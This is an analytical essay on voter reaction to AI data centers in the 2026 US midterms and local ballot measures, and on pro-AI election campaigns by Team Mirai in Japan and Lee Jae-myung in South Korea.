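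Polls taken around the vote seem to contradict each other even more sharply. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called data centers a major factor in their choice. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that 1% named AI as what drove their vote, the least common answer.

| Poll | Who was behind it | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
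| CBS News exit poll | News organization | Whether data centers were a major factor | Over half said yes |
| NBC News, October | News organization | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centers |
| Cygnal, after the vote | Republican polling firm | What drove people's votes | 1% chose AI |
| Hart Research, after the vote | Climate Power | Which party had the advantage on data centers | Democrats by 21 points |

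Most of the difference comes from how many answers a voter could give. Suppose 100 people all say that prices, health care and data centers were major factors in their vote. The pollster then asks which mattered most, and 60 choose prices, 39 choose health care and one chooses data centers. Data centers can therefore be a major factor for all 100 people and the main factor for only one.

The subject also differed, as CBS asked about data centers and Cygnal asked about AI. Reason points out that voters' main worry about data centers is the price of electricity, and that the largest group in the NBC poll chose the cost of living as the top issue. A voter angry about her electricity bill could blame a data center and still choose "cost of living". On this reading, the 1% and 3% figures understate anger at data centers. But the same reasoning makes the exit poll weaker evidence about AI, because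 it partly measured anger about bills.

The sponsors' interests also matter. Cygnal works for Republicans, who had reason to hope the issue hadn't hurt them. But its founder, Brent Buchanan, reported a less convenient finding. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Climate Power had the opposite interest and used its poll in a memo urging Democrats to make technology companies pay for new power supplies and use clean energy. It also reported that neither party had an advantage on data centers in August. If so, Democrats gained one remarkably quickly, though a party that becomes more popular in general often gains on individual issues at the same time.

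None of these polls directly measured how important the issue was to voters. CBS found that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats, but this pattern would appear even if the issue hadn't changed any votes.

The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, reports that 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans in an August survey opposed data centers in their communities. In a group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans with those views, 76 Democrats and 52 Republicans would be opponents. If everyone voted for their own party, as they always had, 59% of the opponents would vote for Democrats, and everyone else would vote Republican by two to one. This difference would exist without data centers changing anyone's vote, because Democrats were more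 likely to oppose them in the first place.

CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still overwhelmingly voted for their party, so the issue evidently didn't outweigh everything else for them. Exit polls can't identify the voters who matter most to this question, those who would have voted Republican if not for the data centers.

### The national swing

Many other factors favored Democrats. Garofalo, who thinks the revolt against data centers foretold the result, also lists high prices, the war in Iran and its effect on gas prices, and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. In the exit polls that CBS News (2026) published the day after the vote, people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats, as did people whose finances had worsened over the past two years.

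The swing was also broad. AP's *Democrats won back support from five key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) describes Democratic gains among groups that Trump had won over in 2024. The Bench counted 33 Democrats who had won or were leading in seats that Trump had carried by at least 10 points. In *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (2026), Yglesias writes that the country was just over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested.

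The timing doesn't fit a large data center effect very well. *Opposition to data centers growing*, a July poll by Emerson College Polling, found Democrats already leading by 53% to 42% among likely voters. If Climate Power is right that neither party had an advantage on data centers in August, Democrats built most of their lead before the issue favored them. Their later advantage on it could still have added to that lead or protected it.

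AI data centers could explain the four points that the forecasts missed only if they changed votes in the last few days, or changed the votes of people whom pollsters weren't reaching. Pollsters ask people how they will vote, whatever their reasons, so anyone who turned against Republicans over data centers in September would have appeared in the October polls as a Democratic voter.

On the other side, the Massachusetts researchers argue that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centers were related, and that Republicans' connections with an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) makes a similar case from a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. Local ballot measures that day also showed hostility to data centers, with voters siding against them in 40 of 41. Data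 centers may also have been part of the economy's effect on the vote, by giving voters something to blame for high electricity bills. If so, it would be a mistake to attribute the swing to prices alone.

Edwards-Levy (2026) finds in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* that the party's voters were united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. That suggests AI was one of many reasons to vote Democratic. Even if AI had only a small effect nationally, it could have decided a few close races.

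### A comparison that could isolate AI

Two attempts to measure an AI effect appeared soon after the vote, and they pointed in opposite directions.

Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from 1, for an AI skeptic, to 5, for an AI booster. It found that 13 (87%) of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were boosters. That figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If 85% of them were also boosters, boosters lost about as often as other Republicans. Republicans also scored much higher than Democrats on support for data centers, averaging 3.64 to 1.97. Any election that went badly for Republicans would therefore have removed many data center supporters, whatever voters thought of data centers.

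The other attempt, an analysis of advertising and results by Dave Vorland cited in Reason, compared Democrats with each other, which removes most of the national swing. It found that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason, which argues that the issue hurt Republicans, suggests that Republican candidates had turned against data centers too, so Democrats couldn't stand out by opposing them. Campaigns also choose their messages, so if Democrats in the hardest races were the most willing to try a new attack, they would have done worse on average even if the attack helped them.

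A stronger comparison would be between voters who had the same candidates on the ballot but different experiences of data centers. Suppose Democrats won 40% of the vote in each of two similar Ohio towns in 2024, and a company then proposed a data center in one of them. If Brown won 49% there and 47% in the other town, the two-point difference would estimate the proposal's local effect, because voters in both towns would have seen the same television advertisements and the national swing would have been the same. A researcher would need many such pairs, since two towns can differ by two points by chance.

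Developers look for cheap land near power lines, and towns with both may already have been moving toward or away from Democrats. Comparing chosen sites with places that narrowly missed out would reduce this problem. The method would also miss any effect that was the same across the state, such as anger over a statewide rise in electricity prices.

A campaign could measure the effect of its own message more directly by mailing leaflets about data centers to randomly chosen precincts and comparing their votes with those of the remaining precincts. Campaigns may well have run such tests privately. No published study of the 2026 election seems to have made either comparison yet, though researchers had had only a month to do so by early December.

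Both would measure the effect of data centers, but voters' feelings about the speed of AI would need a separate test. Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thinks those feelings were important. He said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". A campaign could check this by sending some precincts a leaflet about the pace of AI and others a leaflet about electricity bills. An accelerationist group could add a third leaflet that promised faster AI and measure the effect on its candidate's vote.

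## Local votes on data centers

Local ballot measures let people oppose a data center without also choosing a party, as they would have to in a Senate race. On general election day, November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers. Accelerationists want many more data centers built, so voters in those places were deciding directly on part of the accelerationist program.

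### The 41 measures

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, lists the results of these votes. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The only vote that favored data centers was in Harwood, North Dakota.

| Measure | Where | Number | Result |
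|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centers | California, Florida, Ohio | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, for example on large data centers only | Kansas, Maine, Ohio | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | Maine | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules | Adams County, Ohio | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | Ohio, Wisconsin | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | Perry, Ohio | 1 | Approved |
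| Advisory question opposing data centers | Illinois | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory question supporting data centers | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning land for a data center | Wilmington, Ohio | 4 | Rejected |
| Allowing data centers on a particular site | Boulder City, Nevada | 1 | Rejected |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | Ashville, Ohio | 1 | Rejected |
| Extra review of large industrial projects | Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

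Most of the results weren't close. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports an early count in which 77% of all voters sided against data centers. The wording of the questions doesn't explain such a margin. People who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no, which keeps things as they are. That should have helped data centers in the 28 contests where restricting them took a yes vote, but data centers lost everywhere except Harwood.

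Voters made fewer separate judgments than the number 41 suggests. Four of the measures concerned a single project in Wilmington, and 21 were in Ohio. Many of the Ohio campaigns also had help from the same bipartisan group, Conserve Ohio, which supported charter changes in ten cities and villages and won in all ten (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

Other trackers used different criteria for which measures to count. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes any measure whose question is about data centers, along with voter-approval rules written to stop a data center. Its total was 45, with the same single exception.

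### Wilmington and Piqua, Ohio

Wilmington's four measures would have rezoned four parcels from residential to industrial use. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that a developer wanted the land for a $6 billion data center. In March, a residents' group filed 1,529 signatures for a referendum to overturn the rezoning, equal to nearly half the turnout in the last election for governor. It needed 1,122, or 35% of that turnout. In November, roughly 80% of voters rejected all four rezonings, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

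Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voted overwhelmingly to ban data centers (Ali, 2026, *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*). Voters also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's project (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The project could use up to 1.4 gigawatts of power, 56 times the 25-megawatt limit that four other Ohio cities adopted the same day.

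Residents of Piqua recalled three politicians after a dispute about one data center project. The recall is some of the best evidence that people will vote on this issue. Polls disagreed about how much data centers mattered to voters in the general election, where the issue competed with prices, health care and Trump. Few places face a project as large as Piqua's, so the recall result may not apply to towns where the data center is smaller or farther away.

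### Seven advisory questions in Illinois

All seven Illinois measures were advisory, so the results didn't bind any local government. A yes vote meant support for data centers on five of them and opposition on the other two. Voters sided against data centers on all seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Data centers were already familiar in Illinois, which has more than 200 in operation.

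These advisory votes resemble opinion polls with very large samples. They show which side residents took, but towns gave up no tax revenue or construction work by voting against data centers. Wilmington's voters turned down an actual $6 billion project, which is stronger evidence of what people will sacrifice.

### The exception in Harwood

Voters in Harwood, a town of fewer than 1,000 people near Fargo, rejected a ballot measure that would have required large industrial projects to go through an independent technical review and at least one public hearing. The city would also have needed written findings, backed by "substantial" evidence, before approving a project. The vote was 325 against and 105 in favor (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). News organizations reported this as a vote in favor of data centers, but the measure was about the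 narrower question of how the city reviews large industrial projects.

The measure wouldn't have affected the data center that the company Applied Digital was already building in Harwood. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, denied that the vote was simply a referendum on data centers. He said the rules could have affected other businesses and "would have been financially burdensome to a city our size". A resident could have opposed the measure for those reasons and still disliked the data center.

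The measure's supporters blame the campaign against it. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that the local chamber of commerce and a group of residents jointly paid for mailers urging a no vote. Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the effort for the measure, said the ballot summary had been rewritten to make the proposal sound more burdensome, and thought he would probably have voted no himself if he had read only the summary.

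Their complaint was largely about secrecy. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025. Michael Swartz says residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September. His wife, Amanda, said that "people deserve a say in projects of this scope". Applied Digital replied that it holds more public meetings than the law requires.

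Data centers don't lose every local vote. In Harwood, the mayor and local businesses defeated a restriction by talking about its cost to the town. The result doesn't show that voters there wanted AI companies to build more or move faster.

### Earlier votes, and one in December

A year earlier, voters had begun to punish politicians over data centers' power demands. Georgia elects the five members of its Public Service Commission, which regulates what electric companies charge. In November 2025, Democrats won two of its seats after a campaign in which data centers' effect on power bills became a major issue. They won a third in 2026, taking control of the commission for the first time since 1996, Ruddock reports. These votes were about electricity prices, and the commissioners have no authority over AI itself. Democrats also did well in other states in both years, so data centers can't fully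 explain these wins.

In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, apparently became the first American city to vote directly on the issue. A company was building a data center that President Trump supported in the city of about 12,000 people (Katzenberger, 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum*). Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371, or 66% to 34%, to require the city to get voters' approval before it creates a special tax district for any project costing more than $10 million. Cities use such districts to pay for roads and pipes with the extra property tax from new development. The rule isn't limited to data centers, so some people may have voted for it because they dislike subsidies.

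After Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide data center moratorium, opponents turned to local ballot measures instead, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws. All three six-month moratoriums that voters approved in November were in Maine towns.

McCauley (2026) reports in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that, by November 13, voters had sided against data centers in 46 of the year's 47 measures. In the next vote, on December 1, people in Clarksville, Arkansas, passed two measures approving up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center, according to Platt (2026) in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. That brings the year's total to 46 measures decided against data centers and 3 in favor.

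Clarksville's city council had approved the bonds in July, and residents who objected collected 425 signatures to put each of the two decisions to a vote. Construction had started months before. Opposition began only when the developers cleared trees from the site, according to Platt's earlier report, *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026). McCauley points out that the vote was about financing, not whether to build. Some residents who disliked the project may have thought it was too late to stop.

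Two more votes were due later in December. Hollis, Maine, was to decide on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban on data centers that use 25 megawatts or more.

### What opponents objected to

Electricity bills seem to be the most common complaint. Jamil Davis, an organizer with the group Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people he canvassed brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time". *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) also lists pollution, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. In Harwood, Michael Swartz worried about noise because an elementary school is within a mile or so of the site.

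The loss of farmland can't explain every vote. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer proposed an $8 billion data center on the site of a General Motors plant that closed in 2008, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Voters still chose to require their approval for any project there costing more than $450 million.

Tax breaks make many people angrier. Texas exempts data centers from its sales tax, and Ruddock cites an estimate that the exemption will cost the state close to $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organizer in El Paso, told her that rural Texans saw the people who were closing their schools "giving billions to data centers". The promise of jobs is a weak defense of the tax breaks, because a finished data center employs few people for its cost.

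Some opponents see data centers as part of an older fight over pollution. Mahoney writes that companies are more likely to put them in communities of color and traces the current movement partly to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged Elon Musk's xAI over its facility there.

Almost none of these complaints is about AI itself. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, nevertheless called the revolt "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". He could be right, because people may have other reasons that they don't give in public. A resident who fears for her job has good reason to talk about noise at a zoning hearing, because the board can act on noise. But it's impossible to tell from the local votes how many people did this.

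### Republicans and Democrats

Whalen reports that residents of both Republican and Democratic cities have opposed data centers. Nick Owens, an attorney with Conserve Ohio, described people "putting partisan differences aside". He was promoting his own campaign, but the vote margins support his claim. If a town's voters are half Democrats and half Republicans, and 80% vote against a data center, Democrats can account for at most 50 of those 80 percentage points. At least 60% of the Republicans must therefore have voted against it too.

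The University of Massachusetts survey from August found a larger gap between the parties than the local votes might suggest, and only about half of Republicans opposed a local data center. Republicans may be more hostile in towns that face an actual proposal, or those who don't mind data centers may have been less likely to vote on the measures. No published breakdown of the 41 results by party seems to exist yet.

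### Did the ballot measures exaggerate the opposition?

More than half of the 41 measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mahoney, so they mostly came from places where opponents had organized. In Joplin, Missouri, a group collected about 2,800 signatures against a rezoning but needed about 5,000, so there was no vote. Residents who are happy with their town's data center have no reason to start a petition. The 41 results could therefore make the country look more hostile to data centers than it is.

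Surveys of the wider public suggest that this effect is small. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters nationally said they would oppose a new data center in their community, close to the 77% who voted against data centers in the ballot measures. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, Trapnell reports. Organized opposition probably explains why those particular towns held votes, but it doesn't seem necessary to explain the margins.

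A statewide vote would be a better test because it would include people who live far from any proposed site. Campaigners in Ohio sought a statewide vote on a constitutional ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. They needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1, and the question didn't reach the November ballot.

### From a building to AI policy

An accelerationist could say that local votes on data centers are no evidence of voters' views on AI, because people can support something in general and still object to having it built near them. People who want cheaper housing often oppose an apartment block on their own street, and supporters of clean energy sometimes fight a wind farm nearby.

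Some of the measures fit that argument well. According to Bonatesta, Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development larger than 50 acres, and for smaller ones that need a lot of power or water. A large warehouse could easily exceed 50 acres, so people may have voted for the rule because they dislike big projects of every kind.

Concern about local nuisances explains the bans less well, because a town that bans only data centers can still allow a noisy factory. Ruddock also reports that some Ohio measures were preemptive, with no project to stop. But people there had watched what happened in neighboring communities, and they may have been worried about the same power bills and noise.

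Opposing a local data center is different from wanting slower AI. Whalen cites a University of Massachusetts poll in which only 11% of Americans would support an AI data center in their community. In AP-NORC's September poll, 35% thought AI was developing at about the right speed or too slowly. Even if all of the 11% held that view, another 24% of Americans would hold it without supporting a data center near them. The polls had different samples, so the 24% figure is rough, but the group is probably large.

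Voters who oppose a local data center because of noise or power bills could slow AI down without meaning to. Each town may only want the building to go somewhere else, but developers eventually run out of other places or have to accept sites with worse access to power. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity. If local opposition can block that much construction, the belief that voters can't affect the pace of AI looks weaker.

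### Would payments change votes?

If people mainly object to local costs, companies might win them over with money. Suppose a data center adds $10 a month to each electricity bill in a town of 1,000 households, but pays enough tax to cut each household's property tax by $400 a year. Each household gains $280 a year. If the 100 households nearest the site vote no because of the noise and the rest vote yes for the money, the data center wins 900 to 100.

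Actual voters rejected data centers by about three to one. Perhaps companies offered less than this, or residents didn't believe the savings would reach them. Many people who live far from the site may also have objections that a tax cut doesn't answer.

Clarksville is the closest example of a town accepting such a deal. Its voters upheld the bonds, along with agreements under which the companies make payments in place of taxes. Under such agreements, the city usually owns the property and leases it to the company, which pays an agreed sum instead of property tax. Opponents can fairly call that a tax break. Construction was also already under way, so a resident could have voted yes just to make sure the town got its payments.

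Voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers of very large data centers who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. Ballotpedia counts this as a restriction, but companies that provide the guarantees can still build.

Polls also suggest that support depends on the conditions attached to a data center. Mentioning higher energy bills halved support for a local data center, so a believable guarantee against them might win some people back. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, offering safeguards reduced support for a local ban from a majority to a minority, though people may trust such an offer more in a survey than they would from a real company.

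AI companies seem to have reached a similar conclusion. After the election, OpenAI and others began to promote construction by promising perks and community benefits, according to Rogelberg. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether specific offers like these work. A pollster could describe the same data center to three random groups, offering one a $400 tax cut, another a written guarantee that their power bills won't rise, and the third nothing. If the guarantee won more support than the tax cut, even though the tax cut was worth more, companies would learn that residents care more about avoiding a loss than about sharing in the profits.

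## Japan and South Korea: campaigns that promised more AI

American candidates rarely promised voters more AI in 2025 and 2026, but two campaigns in East Asia did. In Japan, a party founded by an AI engineer won 11 seats in the lower house nine months after its launch. In South Korea, Lee Jae-myung won the presidency after promising to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Both campaigns offered public investment and better services, and benefited from events and issues largely unrelated to AI.

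### Team Mirai's platform

Takahiro Anno is an engineer and science fiction writer who has co-founded two AI startups. He ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and came fifth, with about 155,000 votes. In May 2025 he founded Team Mirai, whose name means "future".

Team Mirai (チームみらい) had detailed plans for AI from the start. In the industry volume of its 2025 manifesto, *政策マニフェスト テーマ別解説版 産業編*, the party called AI the key to Japan's economic growth and noted that fewer than a fifth of Japanese companies were using generative AI. It proposed tax breaks for companies that invest in AI, mainly small and medium-sized ones, and AI-related retraining for about a million people a year. It also wanted more data centers in Japan, support for Japanese language models, and special zones for introducing self-driving vehicles.

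Most of these policies would speed up the use of AI, not the development of stronger systems. For example, a tax break for software that predicts a bakery's sales may help the bakery waste less flour, but it doesn't improve the underlying AI model. Data centers and Japanese language models are closer to what American accelerationists want. The party presented them as a way for Japan to catch up, after the number of Japanese companies among the world's 50 most valuable fell from 32 in 1989 to one in 2025.

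In the same volume, Team Mirai says Japan should take a larger part in writing international rules, including rules on AI safety. It also proposes government guidelines to help companies protect their data when they adopt AI. The party didn't ask for minimal restriction, and it had little regulation to campaign against anyway, because the AI law that Japan's parliament passed in May 2025 contained no fines.

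Team Mirai (チームみらい) also campaigned on many issues besides AI. Its candidate in Osaka in July 2025 was Risako Taira, a mother of three who worked in public relations for technology companies. Her official election bulletin promised economic growth through AI and other technology, along with tax cuts for larger families, higher take-home pay, government services without waiting or paperwork, and an end to scandals over political money.

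At a March 2026 press conference reported by Asia Times (2026), Anno said he wanted to invest boldly in AI, robots, self-driving vehicles and universities, but added that "Bold vision means nothing if people are struggling right now." He also promised lower social insurance premiums and a tax credit for working people. His third theme was using technology to make government more open and efficient. His platform is close to the "better story" that Anton Leicht thinks American accelerationists need, because Anno told voters what they would get and didn't make them wait for the AI to arrive.

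### A manifesto that voters could edit

Team Mirai also used AI to run its campaign. It put its manifesto on GitHub, a website where programmers work on code together. Voters could discuss policies with a chatbot, which helped turn their ideas into proposed changes. In an email interview with HuffPost Korea (조, 2026, *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*), Anno said the party had revised its manifesto during an election campaign in response to such proposals. The party's AI also answered more than 25,000 questions about its policies.

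The party runs a similar website for bills in parliament, called Mirai Gikai ("Mirai Assembly"), which explains each bill in plain language and collects comments. The party's lawmakers have used some of these comments to question the government. One person can currently post many comments, so the totals don't reliably show how many people support or oppose a bill. Anno plans to fix this by linking the site to Japan's national identity numbers.

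*The Untold Story of Japan's Election* (Chai and Crabtree, 2026) describes critics who worried that the party's chatbot, which is based on the American model Claude, could leak information abroad or let foreigners influence Japanese policy. People also found a list of blocked terms that prevented the chatbot from giving detailed answers on certain subjects. This was awkward for a party that promised openness, although people found the list because the party had released the chatbot's code.

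Anno runs for office and wants the public to have more influence between elections. He told 조 that the party's seats were only a means to that end, and that its greatest success would be for other parties to adopt its tools. Asia Times calls the party's approach "technocratic" and compares it to Singapore's government, though it differs from that of the American Technocrats of the 1930s, who wanted engineers to replace politicians.

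The chatbot and website also let voters benefit from AI before deciding whether to support more of it. If people support AI once they benefit from it, as some accelerationists believe, using these tools should have made people more likely to vote for Team Mirai. But the party's existing supporters were probably the most likely to try the tools, so comparing users with non-users would exaggerate any effect.

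### Who voted for Team Mirai?

In the upper house election of July 2025, Team Mirai received 1.5 million party-list votes (2.6%), and Anno won its only seat. In the lower house election of February 8, 2026, the party received 3.8 million list votes (6.7%) and won 11 of the 465 seats, having hoped for five. Asia Times gives a total of 3.97 million votes, which appears to include votes for the party's candidates in individual constituencies. Japanese voters cast one vote of each kind, so that total would count some people twice.

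All 11 seats came from party lists, according to Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026). The party won enough list votes for 13 seats but had to give up two in the Kinki region, which includes Osaka. The two candidates who could have taken them had also run in constituencies, where they won less than the required 10% of the vote, according to Asia News Network's *Japan’s ruling party cedes 14 Lower House seats to other parties*.

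Team Mirai's result was remarkable for a new party, but more than 93% of voters chose another list. Those voters weren't necessarily choosing less AI, because Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, whose Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) won 316 seats, also planned public and private investment in AI. Someone who mainly wanted the government to support the AI industry could vote for the LDP, so Team Mirai's success probably depended more on what it offered that the LDP didn't.

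Team Mirai differed most clearly from the other parties on the consumption tax, a sales tax of 10% on most goods and 8% on food. Chai and Crabtree report that it was the only party to reject a cut outright. Anno argued that the tax pays for social security, that richer people would gain most from a cut because they spend more, and that a later government would find it hard to raise the tax again. In a survey of 50 economists, 88% disagreed that removing the tax on food would benefit the economy.

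Chai and Crabtree think this position helped the party because voters who opposed a tax cut had no other party to vote for. Yamamura and Todo (2026), in *Voter Switching and Policy Preferences*, also write that it attracted people who put sound public finances ahead of short-term relief, though their study is mainly about why voters switched to the LDP. In their survey of about 14,000 people just after the election, Team Mirai was the only party besides the LDP to have gained support since July. The survey left out people over 70, who might be less interested in a party of engineers.

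Masamitsu Takahashi, a commentator at the news agency Jiji Press, disagrees that the tax was a main issue. Writing in *ボーターズ* (2026), the magazine of the voter education foundation 明るい選挙推進協会, he calls the election a vote of confidence in Takaichi. He argues that the tax lost importance once the LDP also said it might suspend it on food for two years.

Both accounts can be right. Suppose 90 of 100 voters want a tax cut and 10 don't. If every large party promises a cut and only one small party opposes it, the 90 have to choose between the large parties for other reasons, such as whether they like the prime minister. The 10 have only one party that agrees with them. If seven of them vote for it, it wins 7% of the vote, even though the tax didn't affect how most people voted.

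Exit polls suggest that Team Mirai's supporters often had no loyalty to another party. Jiji Press' *25 Pct of Nonpartisan Voters Back LDP in Proportional Representation* (2026) reports that 11.4% of voters without a party chose its list, compared with 6.7% of all voters. This fits Anno's explanation that many people wanted to believe politics could change. According to Chai and Crabtree, South Korean newspapers likewise credited the party's "digital democracy" and its refusal to take sides between left and right.

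Team Mirai's support wasn't confined to people who follow politics online. In Jiji Press' *43 Pct Used Social Media, Video Sites for Voting Decisions* (2026), 42.7% of voters said they had used social media or video sites to choose a party, and 7.7% of those people voted for Team Mirai. If the exit poll matched the electorate, they account for about 3.3 points of the party's 6.7% of the vote. The other 3.4 points would then have come from roughly 6% of the remaining voters, a rate only slightly lower than among those who used social media or video sites.

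None of these surveys isolates the effect of the party's AI policies. The most convincing explanation for the party's support is its opposition to the tax cut, because no other party opposed the cut. Distrust of the older parties probably also helped. Anno's expertise in AI may have made his other promises more believable, since voters are more likely to trust a promise to modernize government offices from someone who has built the software.

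Anno has continued to discuss AI and the tax cut together since the election. In a July 2026 interview summarized in News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*, he predicted that AI would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and again urged Takaichi to give up the tax cut. His call for faster lawmaking to keep up with a changing world is about the speed of parliament, not of AI development.

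### Lee Jae-myung's promise to South Korea

AI was a much larger part of South Korea's presidential election of June 3, 2025, but a constitutional crisis had triggered the election. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Lawmakers voted it down within hours and impeached him 11 days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April.

Lee Jae-myung, the center-left Democratic Party's candidate, made AI the subject of his first major policy announcement. He promised 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) of public and private investment in AI, at least 50,000 advanced chips, new data centers, and a free Korean chatbot for every citizen. He wanted to exempt AI businesses from some rules, but the state would do much of the planning and provide some of the money.

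This was closer to a demand for speed than most of what Team Mirai said, because Lee wanted South Korea to quickly develop stronger AI of its own. But he also promised ordinary people benefits besides the free chatbot. In February 2025 he argued that higher productivity from AI should lead to shorter working hours, and he campaigned for a four-and-a-half-day week. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams had made a similar connection between automation and a shorter week ten years earlier. In March, Lee imagined a Korean company as successful as Nvidia, 30% owned by the public, who could then rely less on taxes.

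His main rivals didn't campaign against AI either.

| Candidate | Promises on AI and science | Approach to regulation | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Jae-myung, Democratic Party | 100 trillion won of investment and a free chatbot for everyone | Exemptions for some AI businesses | 49.4% |
| Kim Moon-soo, People Power Party | A public-private investment fund and 200,000 trained AI specialists | Fewer rules for business in general | 41.2% |
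| Lee Jun-seok, Reform Party | Bonuses and pensions for outstanding scientists | Companies in new industries could ask to follow another country's lighter rules | 8.3% |

Kim, the candidate of Yoon's conservative party, also wanted South Korea to become one of the top three AI powers, so voters couldn't support or oppose a national push for AI by choosing between the two leading candidates. The same problem arose in Manhattan's Democratic primary, where the candidates agreed on regulating AI.

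Lee Jun-seok came closest to calling for minimal restriction. His plan would have let companies ask to operate under the rules of whichever foreign country suited them best. He finished a distant third, but his result isn't good evidence of what voters thought of the plan, because he led a small party and was better known for his appeal to young men and his criticism of feminism.

When Gallup Korea asked Lee Jae-myung's voters why they had chosen him, the most common answer was that they wanted to punish the declaration of martial law and end what they considered an insurrection. Lee had campaigned for more AI, but he was also the candidate best placed to benefit from that anger.

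When Lee ran for president in 2022, he promised 135 trillion won of investment in digital technology and lost to Yoon by less than a percentage point, with 47.8% of the vote. In 2025 he won with 49.4%, only 1.6 points more, after Yoon had sent soldiers into parliament. This suggests that a technology program even larger than his 2025 one wasn't enough to win an ordinary election, and that AI probably won him few additional votes in 2025. The candidates and circumstances were different, however, so the comparison can't rule out that AI won him some.

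### Regulation and support since the election

South Korea had a national AI law before the campaign began. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously in December 2024, less than two weeks after it impeached Yoon. The law supports research and data centers, but it also regulates AI companies. Companies must disclose when people are dealing with generative AI and label certain content. Those that use AI for "high-impact" decisions, such as lending or hiring, must manage the risks and provide human oversight. Developers of the most powerful models have further safety duties.

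The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and when the law took effect in January 2026 the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any fines. Some startups still complained that the requirements were vague. An American accelerationist might like the low fines and the support for data centers, but the law is closer to the deal that Leicht recommends to the industry than to a "hands off" approach. None of the leading presidential candidates made repealing the law a main promise.

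Lee's AI program kept the support of both large parties through its first budget. His government proposed to spend 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, about three times the 2025 amount. The opposition objected to parts of the plan, and negotiators cut some of the AI funding before the two parties agreed on the whole budget in December 2025. Members of the US Congress, by contrast, were arguing about who should regulate AI.

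Lee's approval ratings are weak evidence of public enthusiasm for AI. In Gallup Korea's polls, more than half of South Koreans approved of his performance throughout the rest of 2025, but supporters usually gave diplomacy or the economy as their reason. Still, the public clearly didn't turn against him because of AI.

Jobs could become a problem for Lee. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's labor union said it wouldn't accept a single humanoid robot in the company's factories without an agreement. Lee answered that the change was unavoidable and society would have to adapt. His answer resembles the accelerationist belief that nobody can stop the technology, but he had also promised workers a shorter week, and union members may judge him by whether they get it.

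### Why people there worry less than Americans

In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, one of the highest shares in the survey. The figure was 28% in Japan and 16% in South Korea, the lowest in the survey. Most South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited, and a person with mixed feelings might want AI to develop faster, more slowly or at its current speed. The answers therefore can't show that South Koreans disagree with the large majority of Americans who say AI is moving too fast.

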